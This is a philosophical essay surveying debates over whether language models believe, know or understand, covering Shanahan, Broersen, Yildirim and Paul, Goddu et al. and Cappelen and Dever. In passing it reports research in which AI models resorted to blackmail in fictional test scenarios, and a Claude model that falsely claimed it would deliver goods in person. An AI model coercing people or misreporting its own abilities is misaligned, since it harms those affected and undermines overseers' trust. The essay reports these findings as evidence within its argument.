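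Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that further training can give a model a new function. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers began selling it as a toy and adapting it for children. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers do not seem to have reformulated it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues deny that it is a lubricant. Models are more like Play-Doh, because developers do reshape them to answer questions. This is a good reason to reject "all it does is sequence prediction" as a full description of a chatbot. It doesn't affect the point about access, because raters reward answers they approve of, and the model cannot find out whether those answers were right.

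Shanahan accepts that "belief" becomes less misleading when a system searches for sources and revises its answers accordingly, but only for the system as a whole, since the model inside is still predicting sequences. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports on training a model to use documents it is given. The model's score on a test of understanding long documents rose from 62.6 to 69.8, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 18.7. As measured by SimpleQA, the model knew less after training, but a system built on it could answer more questions if it had the right page.

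A system that can retrieve a page may still use it poorly. If it only copies the text, it will pass on the source's mistakes. *The Behavior Gap* (2025) found that customer-service-style agents built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tended to paste retrieved text into their replies, while human experts condensed it.

Tools such as a code interpreter let a system calculate part of its answer instead of drawing it from human writing, and the result can contradict what the model would otherwise have predicted. A system goes further when it acts and observes what happens. Shanahan discussed an early example, SayCan, in which a language model proposed steps for a robot clearing up a spill, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were feasible. He still advised caution, because the model had learned language from text alone and the robot used language for so few purposes.

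Agents like this were rare when Shanahan wrote in December 2022, but are now in everyday use. The software around the model now has a standard name, the "harness", and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the art of using a language model to solve specific tasks "harness engineering". A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and changes the program. This is fairly close to the scene with the pot, because the agent's first attempt failed for reasons unrelated to what people usually write, and it did something different as a result.

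The objection that such an agent has no access to anything outside itself no longer holds for the files and programs it can inspect. Shanahan also objects that AI systems do not share the world, evolutionary history and way of life that people have in common. That is a good reason to be careful when predicting what an agent will do, but a weaker reason to deny that the agent found out its program had crashed.

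### One question, three systems

Suppose someone asks what day of the week it was, in Universal Time, when a person first walked on the Moon. Armstrong stepped onto the surface at 10:56 p.m. on Sunday, 20 July 1969, New York time. Universal Time was four hours ahead, so the answer is Monday.

A bare model receives the question as an unfinished sentence, "In Universal Time, a person first walked on the Moon on a". Most accounts give the date as 20 July, so the model might well put the highest probability on "Sunday". A strong model may instead put it on "Monday", the correct answer. In either case the software picks a word and stops, with no step that would reveal an error.

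A model with search fetches a page that says Armstrong walked on the Moon on Sunday, 20 July, and answers "Sunday" with a link. This answer depends on a source, and a different page could have changed it. But the page uses American time, so the answer is wrong despite the citation.

An agent also drafts "Sunday". It then looks up the exact time and runs a short program that adds four hours and prints the weekday. The program prints "Monday", so the agent replaces its draft. The model inside the agent was predicting tokens throughout, but the program's output changed what it predicted next. The agent still took the time of the landing from a page, as a historian would.

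The agent gave up a claim because of evidence, an ability Shanahan found missing in BOT. A critic could still say that the agent has no beliefs, but would need a reason other than an inability to check. A user who sees only the word "Monday" cannot tell which of the three systems produced it or how much it has already been checked.

### Which thing would be the knower

If the agent knows that the answer is Monday, it is unclear what "the agent" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider several candidates. The model is a poor candidate because it is a fixed mathematical function, which did not change when the program ran. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because data centres in different cities may process successive parts of one conversation, and a single chip may handle several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, the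 model as it runs in one conversation, though they also take seriously two views that involve the persona the model adopts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory. He thinks this entity can survive a switch from one model to another. Keeling and Street (2026) argue for the character that the user seems to be talking to.

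Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights persist through a conversation, and that this is too little for a mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them later. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to these results, one for each combination of attention head, layer and earlier position. Birch could answer that a computer can recalculate all the stored results from the transcript and the weights.

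The choice of candidate can matter in practice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let models reason for a while, then split each conversation into branches and compared the beliefs they could elicit from each branch. The beliefs had changed during the reasoning, so what is true of one conversation may not be true of the model in general. In the Moon example, a second conversation with the same model could begin with "Sunday" again, so it would be misleading to report that the model now knows better.

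### Broersen's disconnect

A system might also have knowledge and fail to use it. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that chatbots have knowledge in roughly the sense that a book does, but denies that this knowledge governs what they say. In what older AI research called a knowledge-based system, different knowledge would probably have led to different behaviour. But a chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly, play a fairly good game, and then make an illegal move. In his view, it learned to state the rules from texts about them and learned to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two abilities.

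Illegal chess moves alone might just be lapses, so Broersen adds a thought experiment about a model trained on texts that misstate the rules but contain games played by the real ones. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, with no sign of a conflict. He concludes that token prediction provides no connection between knowledge and behaviour. In ordinary chatbots the two usually agree only because the people who wrote the training text knew the rules. More training would hide the gap between them without closing it. He thinks training on human feedback widens it, because raters correct a chatbot's behaviour without adding their moral reasons to the text from which it learned to talk about ethics.

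What people say can also be disconnected from what they do. Many English speakers who learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition often do so anyway. Broersen replies that people confronted with such a contradiction give reasons, or change their behaviour or their view, whereas a chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to. But his thought experiment shows only that token prediction permits a disconnect. If statements and conduct agree throughout the training text, a network could improve its predictions by using one to produce the other.

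There is evidence that models do this. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), the fictional chatbot was Axolotl, which favours words that begin with vowels. A model that had first learned descriptions of Axolotl needed four rounds of training on examples to use such words half the time, while a model without the descriptions needed seven. In both experiments, the model's behaviour depended on declarative text in a way that Broersen says never happens.

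The best reply to Shanahan is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. In fictional scenarios where an AI could resort to blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the principles better also tended to behave better. This is a less clean test than Pangolin, because the model could have been imitating the characters in the stories. The trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the connection between the two was incomplete.

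Bare models show something like Broersen's disconnect when they deal with unfamiliar names. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. A simple classifier could distinguish real names from invented ones using a model's internal activations. For models with more than 2 billion weights, it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models were more likely to complete sentences about invented people with specific details, such as a named birthplace, than with something vague and safe.

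Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar signal in the bare version of Google's Gemma 2 and altered it in the chat version. When they strengthened the signal for unfamiliar names, the smaller chat model declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the signal for familiar names, it made up facts about a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. Further training apparently connected the signal to what the chatbot says, whereas Broersen expects such training to widen the gap. He could object that a sense of familiarity is not yet declarative knowledge.

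Stronger models also seem more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They did much worse for weaker models. Broersen could attribute this to the consistency of human authors, but that would not explain why changing the descriptions of Pangolin changes the behaviour. His claim that knowledge never guides behaviour is too strong, though knowledge may guide it unreliably.

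In an agent, the surrounding software can supply a connection that the model lacks. If a program rejects every illegal move and asks for another, the agent will play legal chess even if the rules it can recite don't influence its play. But giving a model tools can also expose gaps in its training. Nearly all of Anthropic's training of Claude 4 against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but not for models that could act through tools. An agent that gives sound answers about ethics or security in conversation may therefore still act badly when it has access to someone's email, so its developers have to test it with that access.

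## The 2024 exchange over whether language models know anything

Broersen allowed that chatbots have the kind of knowledge a book has. In 2024, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a proposal that they have somewhat more, followed by a reply that they know nothing. Yildirim and Paul (2023), a psychologist and a philosopher at Yale, made the proposal in *From task structures to world models*, which had circulated as a preprint the year before. They argue that language models have one kind of knowledge and might acquire some of another.

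### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul call the first kind of knowledge instrumental knowledge, which a system has because of what it can do. A language model has it when it responds well to a wide range of prompts, often with approximately true and relevant answers. They think this takes more than a grasp of word patterns. Text on the internet contains many small tasks, such as summarizing a passage after "TL;DR" or translating a French sentence into the English one printed beside it. A model that identifies the task can better predict the next word, so training on prediction may push it towards finding what they call task structure. Translation might need little else, since a model could learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another without representing the physical world that both describe.

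Worldly knowledge is the kind people ordinarily have. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can imagine the objects and work out how they would roll or tip. According to Yildirim and Paul, such a person uses a world model, an internal representation that preserves the causal structure of what it represents. Suppose that T is what the world does to a situation s over the next second, h(s) is the representation of s, and T′ is one step of mental simulation. The representation preserves the structure if

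h(T(s)) = T′(h(s)).

Simulating the imagined ball gives the same result as letting the real ball roll and then representing where it ended up. The match can be coarse. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether spilled water will run left or right, but tracing the water's path takes a finer one.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. A person who imagined the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases are, given which words tend to occur together. That would work for common phrases but fail for rarer ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, and two prompts are little evidence about any model, but the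 example shows how the two kinds of knowledge could differ in practice.

Yildirim and Paul also think that prediction could lead from one kind of knowledge to the other. A model's weights are too few to store its training text, so the model has to compress it. The most compact way to predict sentences about balls and boxes might be to represent how balls and boxes behave. But there are many ways to compress a text, and Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that models compress text this way. Their main evidence is a small network that learned to track the board in Othello from lists of moves. They expect models trained on ordinary language to acquire only partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, because detailed world models require a lot of resources and many tasks can be done without them.

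### The map, the abacus and the traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project in their two-page letter, *LLMs don't know anything*. A map "does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such things, but the things themselves have none "because they are models", not because they are ignorant. By models they mean tools, which have no destinations to reach or debts to pay. They say that a language model has more in common with these objects than with the people who design and use it.

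The letter gives the strictest form of the verdict "inapplicable." Searle allowed that machines could think, and Shanahan saw no category error in suggesting that a whole question-answering system has beliefs. The letter makes no exception for larger or more accurate models, because improving a model, like improving a map, doesn't change what kind of thing it is.

Goddu and colleagues also object to the name "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists use it for what people and other animals learn from the consequences of their actions, as when a rat presses a lever, gets food, and presses again. Such knowledge can guide action because it is about what makes a difference to an outcome. They say that predicting what comes next, however accurately, is not this kind of knowledge.

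Their example is a sequence of coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, then green again. Someone who watches for a while can predict the next colour. She may still have no idea that the colours come from a traffic light outside, or that they would stop without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work the letter cites, has a notation for this difference. Write G for green on the wall now and Y for yellow on the wall next. The viewer has learned that

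P(Y | G) ≈ 1.

Now suppose someone shines a green torch at the wall while the traffic light is red. The probability that yellow comes next is then P(Y | do(G)), where "do" means that somebody caused G from outside the system. It is close to zero, because the traffic light will turn green next, not yellow. The viewer cannot learn this from the sequence she watched.

Goddu and colleagues count three leaps of faith where Yildirim and Paul admitted to one, and they consider all three absurd. The first is that a model of something could become the thing it models. They argue that ChatGPT seems to write a first draft because engineers designed it to seem like a subject who writes, and that its answers are true and relevant only in the judgment of the people who read them. The second is that a system could progress from linking tokens by probability to grasping the causes involved in a task. The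 links may reflect the truths of physics, and physicists may be able to see that they do, but this does not warrant saying that the system knows physics. The third is treating the model as an agent. Goddu and colleagues first say that models perform our tasks and none of their own, then correct themselves to say that models "do not really do anything at all".

Whether a model of something can also be an instance of it depends on what is being modeled. A computer model of an adding machine does add, but a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet. The question is whether knowing is more like adding or more like being wet. Comparing a language model to a map doesn't help answer it, because a map's reader does nearly all the work, while someone who asks an assistant for the way home doesn't need to be able to read a map. This difference doesn't show that the assistant knows anything, since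 a pocket calculator also saves its user work, but it does mean that the objection needs some support besides the comparison with a map.

### What prediction can teach

The distinction between predicting and intervening might provide that support. Goddu and colleagues are right that observation can fail to show what causes what. If two lamps always go on and off together, the first may control the second, the second may control the first, or a hidden switch may control both. Watching the lamps for longer would not show which explanation is correct, because the record would look the same in all three cases.

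But they make the stronger claim that no amount of prediction from any set of observations can support a grasp of making or doing. Language models train on much more than records of lights. Their training text includes repair manuals, reports of drug trials and complaints about a neighbour who cut the power, all of which describe what people did and what happened next. To predict how such texts continue, it helps to distinguish a barometer that fell before a storm from one whose needle somebody pushed down. A model that did this would be learning about interventions that people had made, as students do from a chemistry textbook before they enter a laboratory.

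Goddu and colleagues could answer that the students already know what it is to make something happen, because they have been doing it since infancy. They cite evidence that children develop a concept of cause from their experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. That evidence concerns how people acquire the concept and doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring it, just as the fact that most children learn words by hearing them doesn't rule out the other ways deaf children learn them.

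Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, give a more general defence of learning at second hand. Following Alexander Bird, they argue that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge just as well as direct experience can. An astronomer can calculate the temperature at the centre of the Sun from other people's measurements and theories, without any sensory contact with it. Since writers have recorded an immense amount of knowledge in text, Gomes and Shyam see no barrier in principle to a model's acquiring some of it. But the astronomer already knows the results she starts from, and whether a model can know anything to start from is the point in dispute. The argument therefore removes the lack of direct experience as an obstacle, but doesn't show that any model has knowledge.

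### Paul's instrumental beliefs

Yildirim and Paul can answer the letter with their own definitions. They define instrumental knowledge by abilities, so a model could have it without having destinations or debts. They distinguish it from causal understanding, which they treat as part of worldly knowledge, and they leave open how much worldly knowledge a model can acquire. The letter's objection to the psychological term is fair, but using another name would resolve it.

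In an October 2024 lecture to neuroscientists in Chicago, *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, Paul (2024) still suggested that a language model realises "a certain type of mind, along with a certain type of knowledge". In January 2026, Paul set out a fuller taxonomy that adapts the three traditional conditions on knowledge to an instrument. The model must have an instrumental belief that p, p must be true, and the belief must be justified, where justification consists in reliable "proper use". Worldly knowledge also requires states that are caused by contact with the world and match its structure.

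In Paul's example, someone asks an assistant which city has the Koraku-en that ranks among Japan's three great gardens, and the assistant correctly answers "Okayama".

If instrumental knowledge consists of abilities, whether the model has an instrumental belief about Koraku-en should depend on what else it can do. It should give the same answer to a rephrased question, tell a tourist to get off the train at Okayama, and correct someone who puts the garden in Kyoto. It need not feel convinced. The truth condition is simple, because the garden is in Okayama no matter who asks. The answer is justified if the user asked in an ordinary way about a subject the assistant is usually right about. Asking for a story in which Koraku-en is in Paris would not be a proper way to find out where the garden is. If all three conditions hold, the model instrumentally knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama. This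 does not give it worldly knowledge of the garden, which requires contact with the world. A model that has only processed text about gardens will have difficulty meeting that requirement.

Now suppose the assistant hallucinates and answers "Kanazawa", the home of another of the three gardens. The answer is false, so the model does not know where Koraku-en is, even if the user asked properly. If it answers "Kanazawa" every time, it has something like a false belief, but if its answer changes from "Kanazawa" to "Mito" to "Okayama", it is hard to attribute any belief to it. "Okayama" is true, but it is a lucky guess from an unreliable process, so it is not knowledge either.

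How reliable a process is depends on how one describes it. An assistant might be right 99% of the time about which cities famous gardens are in, but only 70% of the time about when they were laid out. Its reliability at answering questions about gardens in general lies somewhere in between. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is a problem for every theory that bases justification on reliability, for people as well as machines.

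Paul denies that thermostats have knowledge, even though a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 18 degrees is reliable and, in a manner of speaking, right about the temperature. The definition that Yildirim and Paul gave earlier suggests why. It requires success at tasks across a wide range of domains, including producing a proposition in response to a question, whereas a thermostat only responds to one quantity in one way. The required range is a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases, such as a chess program. But breadth is a reasonable requirement, because having one belief requires having others. Nobody can believe that Koraku-en is a garden, for example, without some beliefs about what gardens are.

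The critics could object to the phrase "proper use". People use tools, and if part of the justification lies in how the user asks, one could say that the user, rather than the model, comes to know where the garden is. The model would be her means of finding out, like a guidebook. To resist this objection, Paul needs most of the justification to come from the model's own workings.

### Five definitions and a survey

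Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and adapted each so that researchers could test a model against it. They say that a model believes p if it assigns high confidence to p relative to the alternatives, for example to Okayama over Kanazawa. They also define a stricter notion, belief+. A model believes+ p if and only if

1. it believes p,
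2. it believes every q that follows from p, and
3. it believes no q that implies not-p.

They then asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with a plain-language statement of each definition of knowledge.

| Based on | A model knows p if and only if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | p is true and the model believes+ p | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
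| Nozick | p is true, the model believes p, and a partly interpretable justification supports p | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Williamson | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Zagzebski | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Austin | the model probably knows, in Sartwell's sense, both p and the relevant propositions that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

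The version based on Williamson is unfair to him, because he holds that nobody can know a falsehood, whereas a knowledge bank could contain many falsehoods.

Fierro and colleagues illustrated the definitions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model generated statements that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The last two statements together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model did not know the proposition in Sartwell's sense. It did know the proposition in Nozick's sense, because it could explain step by step which features of mammals platypuses have. It also knew the proposition in Austin's sense, because the claim that mammals do not lay eggs is true of nearly all mammals.

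Many people would answer the four questions the same way, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal generalization about mammals. The second clause of belief+ is even more demanding. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Mathematicians, for example, accept axioms without believing every theorem that follows from them. By this standard hardly anyone knows anything, so a model's failure to meet it shows little about how models differ from people.

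The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Both groups were more likely to say yes when asked whether language models could know things in theory. On that question, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes, while 21% of the computer scientists said no and 55% said yes. The rest were undecided or found the question unclear.

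Someone who thinks that "know" cannot apply to language models would presumably answer no to both questions. At least a fifth of the philosophers answered no about the present but not about what is possible in theory, which suggests that many of them thought the problem lay with the models of the time. The sample was small (11% of the philosophers is about six people), and the respondents were judging the models of 2024. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that "know" is as obviously out of place for a language model as "blue" is for the number two.

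The definition of knowledge that philosophers liked best, Linda Zagzebski's, requires a belief to arise from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at the truth. This supports Goddu and colleagues' position, because a map doesn't aim at the truth. Fierro and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to test whether a model's predictions meet this condition.

### Tools that act

Being a tool may not prevent something from knowing things. People breed and train guide dogs to serve human purposes and perform their owners' tasks, yet a guide dog knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog, unlike a language model, has needs of its own and a life that can go well or badly for it. They seem to have this in mind, since they trace human learning to "our lives as social, biological organisms". But then their argument depends, rather than on the model's being a tool, on the claim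 that only a living thing, or something with needs, can know anything. Their short letter asserts this claim more than it argues for it.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) mentions a related argument that models lack minds because they did not evolve, and so have not faced the selection pressures that mental states with genuine content may require. It also describes a less committed argument, that engineers can fully explain what a model does without mentioning minds. This argument proves less than it seems to, because we could also fully explain how a guide dog's neurons and muscles get it home without mentioning knowledge.

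Systems that act also weaken the argument about prediction. Suppose an agent built on a language model has a camera pointed at the coloured lights and a motor that works the window blind. The colours vanish when it closes the blind and return when it opens it, so the agent reports that the light comes from outside. It has learned about the cause by intervening. Coding agents similarly change programs and observe the results. Developers also train some models by reinforcement learning on the results of the models' actions. This resembles the way the rat learns from pressing its lever, which Goddu and colleagues contrast with mere prediction.

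But a rat may press the lever out of habit. To find out, psychologists make the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then see whether the rat still presses when the lever delivers nothing. If the rat stops, it was pressing to get the food. Researchers could test an agent similarly by telling it halfway through a job that the user no longer wants one of the results, then checking whether it drops only the steps needed for that result. Passing would be evidence that the agent represents what its actions are for. It would not satisfy a critic who thinks the agent must want the result for itself.

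Lin distinguishes competence from agency and criticises both sides for treating them as the same thing. Enthusiasts infer a mind from broad competence, while sceptics infer from next-token prediction that the model has no access to meaning. Goddu and colleagues infer the absence of knowledge from the absence of agency, which requires a further premise. The definition based on Zagzebski would supply that premise, but the one based on Nozick would not.

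Some people who see models as tools avoid this problem with a different comparison. CRS (2025), who wrote an article on AI as a cultural technology with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, groups language models with writing and printing, which changed how people pass on culture. On this view, a model is "a new form of information retrieval", much like Shanahan's encyclopedia. This comparison explains the source of a chatbot's answer about Koraku-en better than the abacus comparison does. It fits the agent with the window blind less well, because that agent found out something nobody had written down.

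### Whether a new definition changes the subject

Goddu and colleagues could accept that models have all the abilities Paul describes and still object that Paul has changed the subject. They deny that models know things in the ordinary sense, and Paul answers that models know things in another sense. If anyone may redefine "belief" to require only abilities, then showing that models have beliefs is easy and does little to answer the objection.

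Yildirim and Paul are at least open about redefining knowledge. They speak of a "Kuhnian moment", meaning a revolution in what people take knowledge to involve, and they keep a separate name for the ordinary kind. Philosophers call such work conceptual engineering, which Koch and Ohlhorst, in *Heavy duty conceptual engineering*, define as assessing and improving our stock of concepts. Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge is a precedent. Animal knowledge is roughly true belief that manifests the believer's competence, and reflective knowledge also requires a second competence, in judging when to rely on the first. *Kornblith versus Sosa on grades of knowledge* (2018) says that Sosa's distinction must be worth drawing, must not reduce to a familiar one, and must belong to a plausible wider theory of knowledge. These are good tests for Paul's distinction too.

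The distinction seems worth drawing. If a system has only instrumental knowledge of how objects balance, its users should expect errors when they describe a familiar problem in unfamiliar words, as happened with the sphere and the cube.

Because instrumental knowledge consists in abilities, it may just be what Ryle called knowing how to do something, as distinct from knowing that something is so. In that case, "the model instrumentally knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama" would mean only that the model knows how to answer questions about Koraku-en. But Yildirim and Paul define instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions, so they intend more than this. To support the stronger claim, they need an account of instrumental belief that explains what it is for a model to take a proposition to be true, beyond producing the right sentence.

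Whether the distinction fits a plausible wider theory depends on what belief is in people. On some views, including Daniel Dennett's, a person's having a belief is also a matter of behaving in ways we could predict from the belief. If so, instrumental belief is ordinary belief in an unusual setting, and Paul has not changed the subject. If human belief requires something further, such as a stake in being right, then instrumental belief is a different thing with the same name. The 2024 exchange did not settle this. Yildirim and Paul show that "the model knows" can have a definite, testable meaning, which is enough to answer the charge that the word cannot apply in any sense. They do not show, or claim to show, that models have what people have.

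## The case that language models do believe, know and understand

Yildirim and Paul argue that language models have a special kind of knowledge. Other philosophers think that models know things in the ordinary sense. Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the boldest version of this view in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans.

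### From answering a question to having a mind

Their argument starts from what any user can see. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers correctly. Cappelen and Dever then link this ability to others:

- Whatever understands questions in English knows what the words mean.
- Whatever gives reliably correct answers to many questions about a subject knows something about it.
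- Whatever knows something believes it.
- Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals.

Anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers questions can use these links to argue that it has the rest of a mind. Cappelen and Dever offer the links as evidence, not as definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they say, Searle's room shows at most that fluent answers could mislead us. To weaken the evidence, a critic must say what the room lacks and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

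The argument depends mostly on its starting point, which Cappelen and Dever defend by pointing out how good people are at telling things with minds from things without them. Hardly anyone credits a refrigerator with beliefs or denies them to a neighbour, and Cappelen and Dever put the success rate well above 99%. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which followed simple scripts, fooled people only briefly. One company vice-president who typed to it without realising it was a program lost patience after four of its sentences. We also don't need a theory of what minds are to make these judgements, just as we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, although linguists still disagree about what a language is.

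This record is impressive, but people built it up in a world where only people could hold a conversation. Developers train models on human writing, so a model may show the signs we rely on without having a mind. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that what we are good at spotting is people, who happen to have minds. They answer that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But those creatures have minds because their authors say so, so the example shows how readily we attribute minds, not how accurately. Users also disagree with one another. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, described in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside, but if people's sense of what has a mind leads them to disagree this much about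 consciousness, it needs some independent check before we trust it about belief.

To check whether users are only speaking loosely, Cappelen and Dever propose asking them whether they mean what they say. Someone who says that the refrigerator is angry will take it back, while someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it. The test does show that people are not joking, but a driver would also stand by "the sat-nav told me to turn left" without supposing that the device believes anything. "Tell" and "answer" have an undemanding sense that fits devices, and ChatGPT can obviously answer questions in that sense without knowing anything. Answering in a more demanding sense would imply knowledge, but we cannot simply see that ChatGPT does this. The range of what ChatGPT can do supports Cappelen and Dever, since a sat-nav cannot defend its route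 or accept a correction. Their starting point is then a reasonable inference, which is weaker than the plain observation they take it to be.

### Truth, grounding, embodiment and justification

Many objections have the form "knowing requires X, and ChatGPT lacks X". Cappelen and Dever reply to all of them that if answering questions requires X, and ChatGPT answers questions, then ChatGPT must have X. The reasoning is valid, but it will only persuade people who are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions than that it lacks X. Cappelen and Dever therefore also answer the objections separately.

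Some critics say that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that, unlike a liar, it is indifferent to whether what it says is true. Cappelen and Dever reply that having the concept of truth may take very little, such as recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To argue that ChatGPT also aims at truth, they compare training with evolution. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Training similarly preserves weights that score well. The people who wrote the training text were mostly trying to say true things, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that training on it gave ChatGPT the same aim.

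The comparison does not support this conclusion about pretraining. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function, because the noise did not help survival. Pretraining rewards matching the text, whether the text is true or false, so true output looks more like a common by-product. The reply works better for later training in which, for example, a program checks a model's answers to mathematics problems. Weights then survive because they produced correct answers, so by Cappelen and Dever's standard the model does aim at getting mathematics right. They also quote ChatGPT's statement that it always tries to be accurate, but this is poor evidence because models can make false claims about themselves. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business in Anthropic's offices said it would deliver goods in person.

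On grounding, Bender and Koller remark that their octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of objects. Cappelen and Dever think this is an absurd requirement. Like other externalists, they hold that ChatGPT can borrow reference from its training text, just as they can talk about the Tianzi mountains in China without having been there. They add that a few theorists' reactions to an odd story about an octopus cannot outweigh billions of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

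Cappelen and Dever are right that speakers don't have to be able to recognise what they talk about. But Cappelen and Dever have seen other mountains, whereas a model trained only on text has learned all its words from how other people use them. The number of exchanges doesn't help either, because the octopus story is about whether successful conversation shows understanding, and more successful conversation can't answer that.

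Coelho Mollo and Millière give a better reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a model's internal states refer to things if learning selected those states because they carry information that guides successful behaviour. On their account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A model with a camera might learn only patterns among pixels, and a model in a robot might only translate commands for another subsystem that does the moving. Reference depends instead on what the training selected for, which researchers can investigate.

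The objection from embodiment comes from Shanahan, who holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them on evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever first point out that plenty of people are too dogmatic to update properly and have beliefs all the same. This is a weak reply, since even the most dogmatic person notices when it starts to rain. Their second reply is a demonstration. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero, as it should:

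P(red) = 0.999, but P(red | small) = 0.

Shanahan could say that the model only received more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is one way of encountering a fact, and that a system with no senses can still check one report against another. This check works only if the reports are independent. Wittgenstein imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, and a chatbot would be doing much the same if its sources had all copied one another. An agent that can run a program or read an instrument can check in other ways. So the reply succeeds for such agents, but only partly for the chatbot in the marble example.

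Critics also ask what could justify a model in believing, say, that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence. Similarly, fluent speakers rely on their feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical before they can say which rule it breaks, and long exposure to the language has made this feeling trustworthy. Cappelen and Dever reject the answer that the model is justified because it read the fact in its training text, since a model understands no English when training begins and later rejects some of the text's claims.

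But the way people talk largely determines what is grammatical, so exposure to their talk is bound to be a good guide to grammar, whereas it doesn't determine how high a mountain is. A model's inclination to say something about the mountain is evidence of what people write, and is evidence about the mountain only if people write the truth about it. They nearly always write the truth about capital cities, so a reliabilist could accept that the model's belief about Mongolia's capital is justified, but an equally strong inclination might produce the wrong town for the birthplace of a minor poet. The reply therefore works only for some subjects. It also ties belief so closely to what a model is inclined to say that it becomes hard to describe a model that writes fiction or says something it doesn't believe.

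### Ryle on knowing and performing

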